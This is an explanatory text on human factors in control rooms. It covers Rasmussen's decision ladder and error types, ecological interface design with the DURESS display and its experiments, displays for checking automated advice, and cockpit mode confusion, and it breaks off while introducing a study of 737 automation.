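In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped and the reactor core partly melted. The operators were watching the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling circuit under pressure, and saw that its water level was high. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, later told Congress that he had thought this was due to "excess inventory", meaning too much water in the circuit. The crew cut back the emergency water supply, although the reactor needed more.

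Frederick explained that he had interpreted the gauge through the emergency procedure, which covered the accidents the designers had anticipated. Outside those, he said, the instruments "may lead you to make wrong inferences". He added that hardly any of them directly measured what was going on in the system.

Rasmussen used this testimony to show the difference between a sign and a symbol. The crew took the high level as a sign of too much water. Had they treated it as a symbol, they would have asked how the level in this tank could be high while the pressure in the circuit was falling. One possible answer was that water was escaping through the relief valve at the top of the tank.

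Another operator, Craig Faust, told Congress that the crew had several procedures in mind and were still trying to decide which one applied, but that the right one had not been written. The crew could not have known this from the rules they had. When several rules almost fit, it is natural to keep looking for a better one, because the alternative is to start slow, uncertain reasoning while the alarms are still sounding.

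The testimony illustrates Rasmussen's distinction but doesn't test it. Both men explained their actions after the event, and anyone who now reads the high level as a clue to the open valve already knows the valve was open.

### The decision ladder

To find where an operator went straight from a sign to an action, an analyst needs a map of the steps in between. In the 1970s, Rasmussen drew one from his recordings of power-station operators, which became known as the decision ladder. As Naikar (2010) describes it in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the ladder's boxes stand for activities, such as observing, and the ovals between them stand for what the person knows as a result. The left side leads up from noticing something to understanding it. At the top, the person weighs the options and chooses a goal. The right side leads down through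 planning to action.

Hollnagel and his co-authors printed extracts from experiments on a simulated power plant. In one experiment, the experimenter switched off condensate pump 2, a pump that returns water from condensed steam towards the boiler or reactor. The table traces this fault up and down the ladder. The last column is invented, for an operator who has never met the fault and takes every step.

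| Step | Question for the operator | Answer in the pump fault |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Does anything need attention? | Yes, a low-flow alarm has sounded |
| Observation | What do the instruments show? | Hardly any flow in line 2, normal flow in line 1 |
| Identification | What state is the plant in? | Pump 2 has stopped |
| Evaluation | What are the consequences, and which goal comes first? | One pump cannot support full power, and protecting the plant comes before output |
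| Choice of task | What state should the plant be in, and what change will produce it? | Lower power, with pump 1 supplying all the water |
| Planning | In what order should the steps come? | Reduce the turbine load, then adjust pump 1, then isolate pump 2 |
| Execution | Are the actions going as intended? | The operator gives the commands and watches the flow |

The computer's log of the session shows part of this sequence. The alarms came seven seconds after the experimenter disabled the pump. Nineteen seconds later the operator called up the display of the feedwater system, and twenty seconds after that the display of the condensate system. This looks like observation and identification. Eighty seconds later the operator selected a component and gave a command to open it or turn it on. The log doesn't show what the operator was thinking in the meantime.

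In another session, the participant heard the alarms and immediately took them to mean that something was wrong with condensate pump 2, a shortcut from activation to identification. But the participant had just noticed the experimenter typing at a terminal and had called him naughty for starting too soon. People in a simulator expect faults, so a quick diagnosis there is weak evidence that an operator would diagnose a fault as quickly in the eighth hour of a quiet night shift.

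Experienced people rarely go through every step of the decision ladder. In skill-based behaviour, they go straight from activation to execution. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a state, a task or a procedure and skip the steps that would normally lead to it. They can also begin partway along, for instance when a supervisor tells them which pump to start. They can go backwards too, for instance when they discover that the standby pump has been dismantled and have to reassess the state of the plant.

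These shortcuts make skilled work fast, but the person may skip the steps that would reveal a wrong assumption. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen included a "sloppy version" of starting a planned activity, in which the operator sees something, decides that it "looks like it" and goes ahead. At Three Mile Island the crew observed the level but relied on the procedure to identify what it meant.

An analyst tracing a real incident should apply the ladder only after the interview. Hollnagel and colleagues recommended a format from a study of US nuclear plants, in which interviewers recorded separately what information was available and what the operators believed, intended, expected and did. The operators used their own words, and the analyst later translated them into steps on the ladder.

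### The errors to expect

The British psychologist James Reason used Rasmussen's categories to classify errors in his 1990 book *Human Error*. He classed errors in carrying out a sound plan as skill-based. These are either slips, in which a person does something other than what they intended, or lapses, in which they forget to do it. Mistakes are failures of the plan itself. A rule-based mistake comes from applying a rule where it doesn't belong or from having a bad rule, and a knowledge-based mistake comes from faulty reasoning or an inadequate mental model.

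The stopped pump could lead to any of these errors. An operator who means to isolate pump 2 but presses the button for pump 3 has made a slip. Another may have seen many false low-flow alarms and reset this one too, which is a rule-based mistake. A third works out correctly that pump 2 has failed but puts the whole load on pump 1 without realising it will overheat, which is a knowledge-based mistake. Moving the buttons further apart would help only with the slip. The second operator needs a way to tell a real loss of flow from a false alarm, and the third needs a way to check the plan against pump 1's limits.

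For incidents that have already happened, Hollnagel and colleagues wrote a guide that separates what failed from how it failed. The analyst first goes through the steps of the ladder to find the one that went wrong. The guide then offers typical mechanisms:

- in a practised routine, the act may lack precision, happen at the wrong place, or give way to a more familiar routine;
- in a situation with a known rule, the operator may fail to notice that things have changed, respond to one familiar cue and ignore the rest, or forget a single step;
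- in a new situation, the operator may fail to look for information, assume it, misinterpret it, or overlook a side effect.

The categories came partly from an analysis of 200 reports of events at US nuclear plants. The guide groups errors of reasoning together because its three authors did not yet know enough to divide them further. They hoped to learn enough from studies on training simulators.

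Aircraft maintenance records give some idea of how common each type of error is. In a 1997 study by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, most of the human errors in maintenance incidents were rule-based mistakes, and many of these involved mistaken assumptions. Slips and lapses contributed to about a third of the incidents. *An analysis of aircraft maintenance incidents using psychological and cognitive engineering knowledge* applied Rasmussen's categories to 109 incidents and found that more than 60% involved rule-based performance.

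These proportions are not error rates, because they leave out the work that went well. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, a study of 99 errors reported by 72 mechanics, explains that skill-based errors appear in significant numbers in accident records, although people generally consider practised behaviour reliable, because the work offers so many opportunities for them. Suppose a mechanic performs 10,000 practised acts and makes 10 slips, and also diagnoses 20 unfamiliar faults and gets 4 wrong. A designer who counted only the errors would spend money on preventing slips, even though a diagnosis was 200 times as likely to go wrong as a practised act.

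### Making the prediction

When a plant hasn't been built yet, there are no incidents to classify, so the designer has to predict behaviour from the situations that operators will meet.

1. List the situations, including faults, and say who will handle them. Two questions from Hollnagel and colleagues' guide help to sort them. Has this operator done the task often enough to need no special planning? Does the operator know in advance that it is coming?
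2. Predict the kind of behaviour in each situation. Practice makes skill and rule more likely. Advance warning gives people time to rehearse a rule or to reason one out before they need it.
3. For each unfamiliar situation, write down what the operator will notice first. Then look for a familiar situation that begins in the same way, and assume that the operator may apply the rule for that one.
4. Find the reading that would tell the two situations apart, and check whether the operator would have any reason to look at it.

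For the factory's water tank, the first two steps might produce this table:

| Situation | Practised? | Warning? | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the tank before a shift change | Yes | Yes | Skill and rule |
| Mains water fails | Yes, in drills | No | Rule, recalled without rehearsal |
| First week with a new boiler | No | Yes | Reasoning in advance, then a new rule |
| Drain valve starts to leak badly | No | No | Reasoning, or a rule that belongs elsewhere |

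The bad leak needs the most attention. The operator first notices that the level is falling and may open the inlet further, which is the rule for when the boiler draws more water. If the inlet can supply enough, the level recovers and the rule seems to have worked, but the leak continues. The operator could distinguish the two cases by checking the outlet meter, which shows a higher flow only when the boiler is drawing more. But an operator who already believes that the boiler is drawing more has no reason to check it.

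The mains failure presents a different risk. The operator will probably choose the right procedure, but has to recall it suddenly and may leave out a step. A checklist would help with that, but it would do little for an operator who has mistaken the leak for a boiler using more water than usual, because that operator would pick the wrong checklist.

The designer can then test the predictions on a simulator or mock-up. In the method Hollnagel and colleagues described, the experimenter first writes down the expected sequence of decisions and marks the critical points. After the session, the experimenter compares this sequence with what the operator did, and within hours replays selected parts to the operator, who explains what each action was for. Rasmussen thought that, for this purpose, comparing the predicted strategy with the one the operator used was usually more informative than measuring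 speed or accuracy. An operator can reach the right answer quickly by a shortcut that will fail next time.

The choice of participants affects the result. People with long experience of another control desk have habits that interfere with using a new one, while beginners find nearly everything difficult. Hollnagel and colleagues recommended a mixture, including people who know the plant's technology but have never operated it.

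### Do the categories predict anything?

The scheme only names what has already happened if the analyst infers familiarity from the operator's behaviour, calling a situation familiar when the operator follows a rule and unfamiliar when the operator stops to think. Used this way, the categories can never be wrong. Hollnagel classed the ladder as an inductive theory, meaning one that generalises from observations, and such a theory still has to be tested on cases that were not used to build it. The analyst can avoid circular reasoning by rating how familiar a situation is before anyone sees what the operator does, as the procedure above requires.

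Rasmussen thought designers could do a great deal with a qualitative model that predicts which category of behaviour a given interface will bring about, though he did not claim to predict individual actions. He and his colleagues later stated a similar aim for their whole method of work analysis, which was to predict what kinds of changes in behaviour a new information system would bring about. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook make the same distinction for research on error in general. They consider predictions of when errors will happen, and how many, to be very weak, but predictions of which kinds will happen to be often good. One of their examples is a 1947 study of military pilots by Fitts and Jones, who traced misread instruments and wrongly operated controls to particular features of the cockpit.

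Maintenance studies offer some support. Hobbs and Williamson, in *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, collected 619 safety occurrences by questionnaire, 96% of them related to the actions of maintenance staff. Each type of error was associated with a particular set of contributing factors, which there would be little reason to expect if the types were merely labels. But the mechanics reported both the errors and the circumstances, so their own ideas about what causes errors could have produced some of the pattern. In the study of 109 incidents, the error types and other factors examined, such as interruptions, could explain almost half of the rule-based incidents, even though the researchers already knew the outcomes.

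Attempts to attach numbers to the categories have had mixed results. In the 1980s reliability engineers developed the human cognitive reliability correlation, a formula that used the three categories to estimate whether a control-room crew would respond in time. Experiments for the nuclear industry only partly confirmed its basic hypotheses. Rasmussen had warned in 1983 against rushing to quantify human performance. He thought numerical models suited practised behaviour far better than reasoning about unfamiliar events, which are the events for which safety analysts most need numbers.

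### Do analysts agree on the category?

Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen admitted that the steps of their ladder were ambiguous and that analysts needed conventions to classify the same error in the same way. One convention puts a misdiagnosed fault under identification. If a technician diagnoses the fault correctly but plans the replacement badly because of a misunderstanding about the equipment's internal state, the error belongs under procedure, even though the technician has also misidentified something. Another convention was to classify only the first error in a chain, since routine reports contain too little information to judge the later ones.

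Different schemes also classify similar errors differently. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation connected many rule-based mistakes with mistaken assumptions, whereas the 1981 guide lists "information assumed, not observed" among the failures of an operator reasoning about a new situation. Reason treats a forgotten step as a lapse at the skill-based level, but the guide places it among the failures of an operator recalling a known procedure. Percentages from studies that use different schemes are therefore hard to compare.

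Knowing the outcome also makes it harder to judge how an operator was reasoning. Woods and Cook describe an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthetists judged the same care substandard when they read that the patient had been harmed, and acceptable when they read that the patient had not. In other experiments, people who knew how something ended overestimated what they would have foreseen, even after being warned about this bias. An analyst who knows that a valve was leaking may decide that the operator reasoned badly about the leak, when the operator had no reason to suspect one and was following a sensible rule.

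A team can limit the damage by having two people separately classify the same incidents, using descriptions that stop before the outcome, and then discuss the cases where they disagree. If one analyst calls an error a lapse and the other calls it a forgotten rule, the disagreement is harmless because both will probably suggest a reminder. It matters more if one says the operator applied the wrong rule and the other says the operator reasoned from a wrong model, because the first would suggest making the cue more distinctive and the second would suggest showing how the plant works.

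### Do experts reason when a case is unfamiliar?

According to Naikar, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues conducted more than 150 interviews with experienced decision makers, including fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and design engineers, about critical decisions they had made under time pressure. Very few had compared several options. Instead, they recognised the type of situation, which immediately suggested what to do. Sometimes they first imagined carrying out the action, and if they foresaw a problem, they changed it or considered another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

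If experts work like this in the hardest moments of their careers, designers may be wrong to expect careful reasoning from them in an emergency. Naikar replies that Klein's model covers familiar situations, while the ladder also covers unfamiliar ones and the work of novices. A fire can be urgent and dangerous but still familiar to someone who has fought hundreds. On this reading, Klein's experts were taking the shortcuts that Rasmussen had already observed in power stations.

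This reply is sound but incomplete, because Klein's findings also cover cases that do not match a known type. In those cases, the experts collected more information, checked which interpretation fitted best or tried to build a story that would explain the inconsistencies. They were still trying to recognise the situation, but building such a story requires some idea of what causes what. So does imagining how an action will turn out, which Rasmussen described as testing a plan in thought. A single decision can therefore alternate between recognition and reasoning, and predicting only one of them may be too simple.

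Interviews can mislead because people may remember a decision as more orderly than it was. Still, Klein's account and Faust's account of the search for a procedure at Three Mile Island both suggest that designers are safer assuming experts will first try to recognise an unfamiliar fault, and will begin to reason about the plant only when a reading plainly contradicts the match.

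## Designing a display that shows how the system works

Operators who have matched a fault to the wrong rule usually keep following that rule until a reading plainly contradicts their diagnosis. This can take a long time on a conventional control desk, because each instrument shows one measurement and the contradiction often lies in the relationship between several. In the late 1980s, Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design, a method for making such relationships visible.

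They took the word "ecological" from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people see what their surroundings allow them to do. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Gibson's account of driving, in which the driver steers within a "field of safe travel", the region ahead that the car can enter without a collision. A driver sees this region through the windscreen. Nobody can look into a reactor and see whether heat is leaving as fast as the core produces it, so a designer has to draw that relationship on a screen.

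### The aim and the three principles

Rasmussen and Vicente (1988) stated in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* that the method aims for a display that supports skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour without forcing the operator to use a higher kind of behaviour than the task requires. A display fails if the operator has to do mental arithmetic to hold a flow steady. It also fails if it has a clear button for every foreseen fault but gives the operator nothing to reason with when an unforeseen one occurs.

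Four years later, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) made the full argument in *Ecological Interface Design*. They cited evidence that people prefer to act on what they can see, even when the display isn't suited to it. In an experiment by Hollnagel, control engineers treated a process as if it were physically laid out like the picture on their screen, although they knew enough engineering to do better. Designers should therefore make the visible cues trustworthy, since operators will rely on them anyway.

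Cues are not enough, however, because some events are new to everyone. Designers often list possible faults and display what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that this method cannot cover a fault nobody anticipated. They proposed starting from the constraints that hold while the plant works properly, because a fault breaks at least one of them even if nobody foresaw it.

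They gave one design principle for each kind of behaviour:

- **Skill.** Let the operator act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's pointer instead of typing a command. Small visual elements should combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into practised routines.
- **Rule.** Give each constraint in the plant its own consistent cue, so that the same appearance always means the same state.
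- **Knowledge.** Show the plant at all the levels of the abstraction hierarchy, so that the display serves as a mental model outside the operator's head.

The principle for skill draws on an example from music. A novice reads and plays one note at a time, whereas an experienced player sees a group of notes and plays them in a single practised movement. This works because the notes on the page are grouped in the same way as the hand movements that play them.

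Three Mile Island shows what the principle for rules is meant to prevent. The water level that misled the crew was usually a good cue to the amount of water in the cooling circuit, but not once that water began to boil. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the display should have let the crew see directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions. Leo Beltracchi had already designed an overview display along these lines, which plots the state of a nuclear plant's water and steam on a diagram of its heat cycle.

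The principle for knowledge reduces what the operator has to remember. An operator reasoning about an unfamiliar fault has to trace a chain of causes and side effects while keeping track of the current readings. If the screen shows how the causes and effects are connected, the operator can give more attention to the problem.

### Drawing the display for DURESS

The standard example of the method is DURESS, short for Dual Reservoir System Simulation, a small simulated plant that Vicente designed for research. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either of two reservoirs, each with its own heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting an outside demand for water from both. The operator controls the valves, pumps and heaters, and the plant responds to all of them with a delay.

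In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) designed a display in steps, starting by choosing what to show at each level.

| Level | What the DURESS display shows |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Target temperatures and the demand for water |
| Abstract function | Mass and energy entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalised function | Flow of water in each branch, and heating rates |
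| Physical function | Settings of valves, pumps and heaters |
| Physical form | Relative positions of the components, and the pipes between them |

The next step is to find the equations that bind these variables. For each reservoir there are three:

growth in volume = (water in − water out) ÷ density

growth in energy = energy in with the water + energy from the heater − energy out with the water

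temperature = energy stored ÷ (volume × density × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of a substance by one degree, about 4.2 kilojoules for water.

Each equation then gets a shape that obeys the same rule. For the mass balance, the length of a horizontal bar at the top is proportional to the inflow, and the length of a bar at the bottom is proportional to the outflow. A line joins their ends, beside a vertical scale for the volume. If the two flows are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same. If the bottom bar is longer, the line slants outward toward the bottom and the volume should fall. The further the line leans from vertical, the faster the volume should change. The energy balance has the same shape, but its top bar is divided into energy from the incoming water and energy from the heater.

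Reservoirs fill and empty in normal operation, so a slanted line alone does not indicate a fault. A fault appears as a mismatch between the slant and the change in volume. If the line is vertical but the volume keeps falling, the operator sees the same kind of mismatch that revealed the leak in the factory's tank, without having to compare three numbers. The operator can notice this even if the designer never listed "leak in reservoir 1" as a possible fault.

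The temperature equation needs a different shape. A diagonal line lies between the energy scale and the temperature scale, and becomes steeper as the reservoir fills. Another line runs horizontally from the current energy level to the diagonal, then drops to the temperature scale at the current temperature. When the diagonal is steeper, the same energy gives a lower temperature because it is spread through more water.

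Some invented numbers show why this is useful. Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 kilograms of water at 40°C. Measured from 0°C, it stores 168 megajoules. The operator adds 250 kilograms at 10°C, which brings another 10.5 megajoules. The stored energy has risen to 178.5 megajoules, but the temperature has fallen to 34°C:

178,500 kJ ÷ (1,250 kg × 4.2 kJ per kg per degree) = 34°C

On the display, the energy level rises while the diagonal becomes a quarter steeper, and the temperature moves left. An operator who sees this a few times may realise that it is better to settle the volume first and then adjust the heater, because changing the volume disturbs the temperature but changing the heater does not affect the volume. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment on a similar system in which most people took about 12 trials to discover this strategy. They expected the new display to make it easier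 to find, but did not test this in the 1990 paper.

The last step is to connect the controls to the picture. Operators drag a small triangle to set a valve or heater, and click on a pump to start or stop it. They can see the effects at every level but can act only on individual components. Vicente and Rasmussen considered letting operators set a mass flow directly and having the computer adjust the valves, but several functions share the same equipment, so changing one could disturb another.

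### What separate readings leave to the operator

Vicente and Rasmussen used the example of tying a shoe to illustrate why a display with one indicator for each sensor is hard to use. The operator would type commands to two robot arms while watching 15 dials, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. The operator would have trouble seeing that a lace had snapped. Replacing the dials with numbers on a computer screen would not help, since the operator would still have to combine the readings.

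The same applies to a temperature fault in DURESS. On a display of separate readings, an operator who sees the temperature drop has to remember what temperature depends on, find the relevant readings and calculate whether they fit. On the ecological display, the operator can first check the slope of the diagonal. If it has changed, the cause lies in the volume, and the operator should examine the mass balance. If it hasn't, the energy must have changed, and the bars show whether the change is in the energy entering or leaving, and whether the incoming water or the heater is responsible. This is the search from purpose down to equipment that Rasmussen and Lind had recommended.

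Separate readings are still useful. To find a blocked valve, an operator compares the valve's setting with the flow through it, and the DURESS display shows both. Aircraft also need to keep familiar instruments because, according to van Paassen and colleagues, standard instruments and pilot certification require a new display to be added alongside the existing ones at first, in a matching format.

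### What the experiments found

Vicente and Rasmussen tested the principle for knowledge-based behaviour with two DURESS displays. One showed only the component settings and the variables the operator had to control, while the other also showed the flows and balances. Novices and people with theoretical expertise watched 25 to 30 seconds of the plant's behaviour, then recalled the final values and said what state the plant was in. They had only one session to get to know each display and received no feedback and no training in diagnosis, so they could not rely on practised rules.

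The fuller display led to better diagnoses, mainly among the experts. People who remembered the flows and balances accurately tended to diagnose accurately, whereas memory for the component settings had no significant relation to diagnosis. This fits the theory, but the fuller display contained more data as well as better pictures. The researchers partly addressed this by including sequences that broke the laws of physics. People remembered those sequences less well even though the graphics were the same, so the pictures alone could not explain the advantage in memory. The experiment still could not show whether the same extra data in plain numbers would have improved diagnosis as much.

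Running a plant for months is very different from watching it for half a minute, so Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente had six people operate an interactive version, DURESS II, over six months. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* compares an ecological display with a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. The participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end, each group switched to the other's display. Overall, people detected and compensated for faults faster, and diagnosed them more accurately, with the ecological display.

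Individuals differed substantially, and with only six participants, one unusually able person could change a group's average. In a 1998 paper on what the participants had learned, the same three researchers reported that the ecological display could lead to a well-organised understanding of the plant, but only in people who thought about the feedback it gave them. Those who learned only the display's surface patterns could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. If a display lets people control a plant by following these patterns, some of them may therefore be unprepared for events that require reasoning. Borst, Visser and colleagues, who later examined whether ecological displays build expertise, called the six-month results encouraging but noted that the studies had reported several limitations.

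Vicente (2002), in *Ecological Interface Design*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the method improved performance in situations that required problem solving. He also noted that nobody had yet tested it with professional workers in a full-fidelity simulator.

Catherine Burns and another group of colleagues published such a test in 2008. Crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with traditional, more modern and ecological displays, and the researchers measured how well they understood what was happening. The ecological displays helped in scenarios for which the crews had no procedure, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. No other effect was pronounced on both of the study's measures. This is roughly what we would expect from Rasmussen's categories, since a crew with a suitable procedure can act on rules and has less need for a picture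 of the plant's constraints.

An ecological display showed a broader advantage in a test with army officers. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced officers used an ecological display and an experimental version of an existing one in simulated tactical operations. The seven measures included reports on the status of friendly and enemy forces, workload and access to information, and the ecological display did significantly better on six. Because these measures mostly concern finding and reporting information, they don't show how the officers would have handled an event that neither display's designers had foreseen.

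A manager deciding whether to pay for such a display should therefore consider what work it will support. The evidence that these displays help is strongest for diagnosing unfamiliar faults. It gives less reason to replace the display used for a routine start-up that operators already perform well.

### When the picture is wrong

Operators tend to believe a good picture, so a false picture can mislead them more than a false number. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that sensors are noisy and that some quantities, especially at the higher levels, have no sensor. A computer has to calculate those quantities from other readings, and the calculation can hide a failure.

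Return to the reservoir with 1,000 kilograms of water at 40°C. Water enters at 10°C and leaves at 2 kilograms a second, and the heater supplies 252 kilowatts to hold the temperature steady. Now the temperature sensor sticks at 40°C and half of the heater fails. Suppose the computer calculates the stored energy from the temperature reading, and the heating rate from the heater's setting. It then computes the energy balance as follows:

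energy in = 84 kW with the water + 252 kW from the heater = 336 kW

energy out = 336 kW

The balance line is vertical, and the temperature figure fits its equation because the computer used that equation to draw it. In reality, the heater supplies only 126 kilowatts, and the water begins to cool by 1.8 degrees a minute. If a meter measured the heater's actual power, the display would reveal the problem by showing less energy entering than leaving, while the stored energy, calculated from the stuck sensor, did not fall.

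A designer can look for such cases before building anything by assuming that each sensor in turn sticks, drifts or reads zero, and working out what every shape on the screen would look like. If every shape still looks normal, the display needs another independent measurement, or at least a mark on each value that the computer calculated. The original DURESS display shows the heating rate separately from the heater's setting, but this protects the operator only if the rate is measured.

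Noise limits the display's accuracy even when every sensor works. If an inlet meter and an outlet meter each have an error of up to 2% at 10 kilograms a second, the difference between them can be wrong by 0.4 kilograms a second. A line that leans by that amount may reflect only measurement error. If the display draws it as an exact line, operators may look for faults that don't exist or learn to ignore small deviations, including real ones. Vicente and Rasmussen called for experiments on how well performance holds up under this uncertainty.

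The analyst may also have left something out. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people used a branching diagram of possible faults to judge how likely each kind was. When the researchers removed some branches, people largely ignored the missing possibilities, and so did technical experts. In a study of management decisions by Smith, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram. A display that appears to show the whole plant can therefore discourage operators from thinking about what it omits.

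In defence, Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the laws of conservation still hold during a fault, and that the plant's design limits the equipment available for dealing with it. A display that shows both should therefore remain useful in conditions nobody predicted. This is convincing for detecting a leak, because missing water disturbs the mass balance wherever it goes, but less so for explaining one. If a cracked pipe drips onto an electrical cabinet, the mass balance shows the loss but does not connect the water to the electricity. In the shoelace example, Vicente and Rasmussen conceded that the tension in the lace would help with the diagnosis but would be missing from the dials because the designer had not considered it relevant, and they wrote that the operator has to "trust the designer".

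Operators therefore need training in what the display leaves out as well as in how to read it. Vicente and Rasmussen intended their displays for experienced, rigorously trained operators, and expected instruction to remain especially important for dealing with faults.

### What the method costs and what it leaves open

DURESS has two reservoirs and a few equations, whereas an industrial control room may have thousands of instruments. For a real plant, someone has to build the hierarchy, check it with the people who work there, find or derive the equations, and revise all of this when the plant changes. Vicente and Rasmussen admitted that designers who don't know the constraints cannot build the hierarchy. A team with limited money can start with the parts of the plant where an unforeseen fault would do most harm, but it has to include everything that exchanges mass or energy with those parts,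 or the balances will be wrong.

The method also leaves the designer to decide which time span a display should support. According to van Paassen and colleagues, a pilot may have seconds to avoid a mountain, minutes to change course and hours to manage fuel. Their terrain-avoidance display shows how long the aircraft needs to begin a steady climb, because those seconds matter, but their display for planning a whole trajectory leaves this out. They wrote in 2018 that designers had generally supported one time span at a time and had not yet combined several in one display. Fault diagnosis is less important in a cockpit than in a power station, because a crew typically restores what functions it can, finds somewhere to land and leaves the repair to mechanics.

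After choosing which constraints to show, designers must still decide how to show them. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* compares two tools for air traffic controllers, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver and the Solution Space Diagram. Both help controllers keep aircraft apart, but they represent the conflicts and possible responses differently. Vicente and Rasmussen thought designers should use analysis to decide what a display contains and experiments to decide its form.

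This freedom has led to misunderstandings. John Flach, a psychologist who helped to develop the method, often gets asked what an ecological display looks like. In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), he replies that the question has no answer, because the name refers to a process for exploring a field of work, not a style of graphics. He illustrates this with four displays that came from the process. To recognise an ecological display, a buyer should therefore ask which constraints the designers found and how each one appears on the screen, rather than look for funnels or triangles.

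Projects under the same name also differ in how they apply the theory. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological interface design two decades on*, reviewed the applications since 1992 and asked in their subtitle what had happened to the categories of skill, rule and knowledge. This matters when comparing results, because a display can follow the principle for knowledge by showing the whole hierarchy and still be awkward to operate. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, discussed usability concerns and misconceptions from their own projects and others'. They expected the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers focused on supporting "productive thinking". Dropping the word would end some arguments over the label, but buyers would have less to check, since almost any designer can claim to support productive thinking.

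### Displays for automated advice

When software recommends an action, the operator has to decide whether to accept it. An ecological display can help by showing the constraints that any good recommendation must satisfy. Most examples come from air traffic control, because the main constraint, a minimum distance between aircraft, is easy to state and can be drawn.

The Solution Space Diagram shows a controller which speeds and headings would bring a selected aircraft too close to another. The geometry is simple if both aircraft fly straight at constant speed. If they must stay 5 nautical miles apart, the forbidden wedge lies between two lines that run from the selected aircraft and just touch the sides of a circle of that radius around the other. The two will come too close if the selected aircraft's motion relative to the other points into this wedge. When they are 50 miles apart, the wedge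 extends about 6 degrees either side of the direct line between them, and at 10 miles it extends 30 degrees. Adding the other aircraft's velocity converts the wedge into a set of forbidden speeds and headings for the selected aircraft, so the controller can see whether the software's advice falls inside it.

*Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice* reports a 2017 experiment in which 16 participants used a prototype of this diagram to monitor automated advice and intervened when they needed or wanted to. The ecological support significantly improved their detection and diagnosis of faults in a complex traffic scenario. Its explicit links between possible actions and the goals they served also appeared to make participants more inclined to take over control, an effect that seemed unrelated to faults. This is useful if the advice is poor, but if the advice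 is usually better than the controller's own solution, the display could make the combined performance worse.

A controller can use the diagram to check advice only against the data the diagram receives. If the display and the advisory software both use a false position for an aircraft, bad advice may appear safely outside every forbidden region. To detect the error, the controller needs an independent source, such as a radar track to compare with the position the aircraft reports. Rasmussen and Lind warned in 1981 that a computer whose displays did not match the operators' ways of working could leave them with the harder job of evaluating the computer.

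Designers must also decide how closely advice from machine learning should resemble what the controller would have done. In a 2022 study, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli built a learning system that could adapt its conflict solutions to individual controllers, and tested it with 34 controllers. They varied how personal the advice was and how much the system explained. How closely the advice matched a controller's style affected the controllers' performance in resolving conflicts, their acceptance of the advice and their ratings of it. However, acceptance is a poor measure of a display's value, because a controller can readily accept a familiar solution that is wrong.

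*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, points to the same risk. It examined 11 operational goals for which controllers might want an explanation of AI advice. Controllers most clearly needed one when they wanted to record a decision and its reasons for later reference. They were less likely to seek one when the advice agreed with their own approach. The study did not test an ecological display, but its result bears on when to show the constraints. A controller who has made the same mistake as the software has little reason to ask for an explanation, so the display should show the forbidden regions before anyone asks.

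## Checking that an operator's model of the automation is good enough

Software that advises an air traffic controller leaves the final action to the controller, but an autopilot flies the aircraft itself, so the pilot has to know what it is about to do. Understanding how aircraft fly is not enough. A pilot who pulls the throttles back knows that the engines will lose power, but may not know that the automation will push the throttles forward again.

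The difficulty comes from modes, which are states of an automated system that determine what a given input does. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe a cockpit display on which pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. Settings of 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same on this display. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses only about 600 feet a minute, so a pilot who mixed up the two modes could descend about four times as fast as intended.

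Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. With early word processors, this did no harm until the user pressed a key. Cockpit automation also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or gets too slow, so a pilot can get into trouble without doing anything.

Sarter and Woods give the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 as an example. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by descending, regardless of any altitude limits in the flight plan. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways, one of which was easy to miss. Selecting a lower altitude also activated open descent if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising how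 close the aircraft was to the target. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the aircraft to recover with its engines idling.

### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a set of computers that can follow a programmed route, altitude and speed. Pilots program it through a keyboard and screen, or use a separate panel to set individual targets such as a heading.

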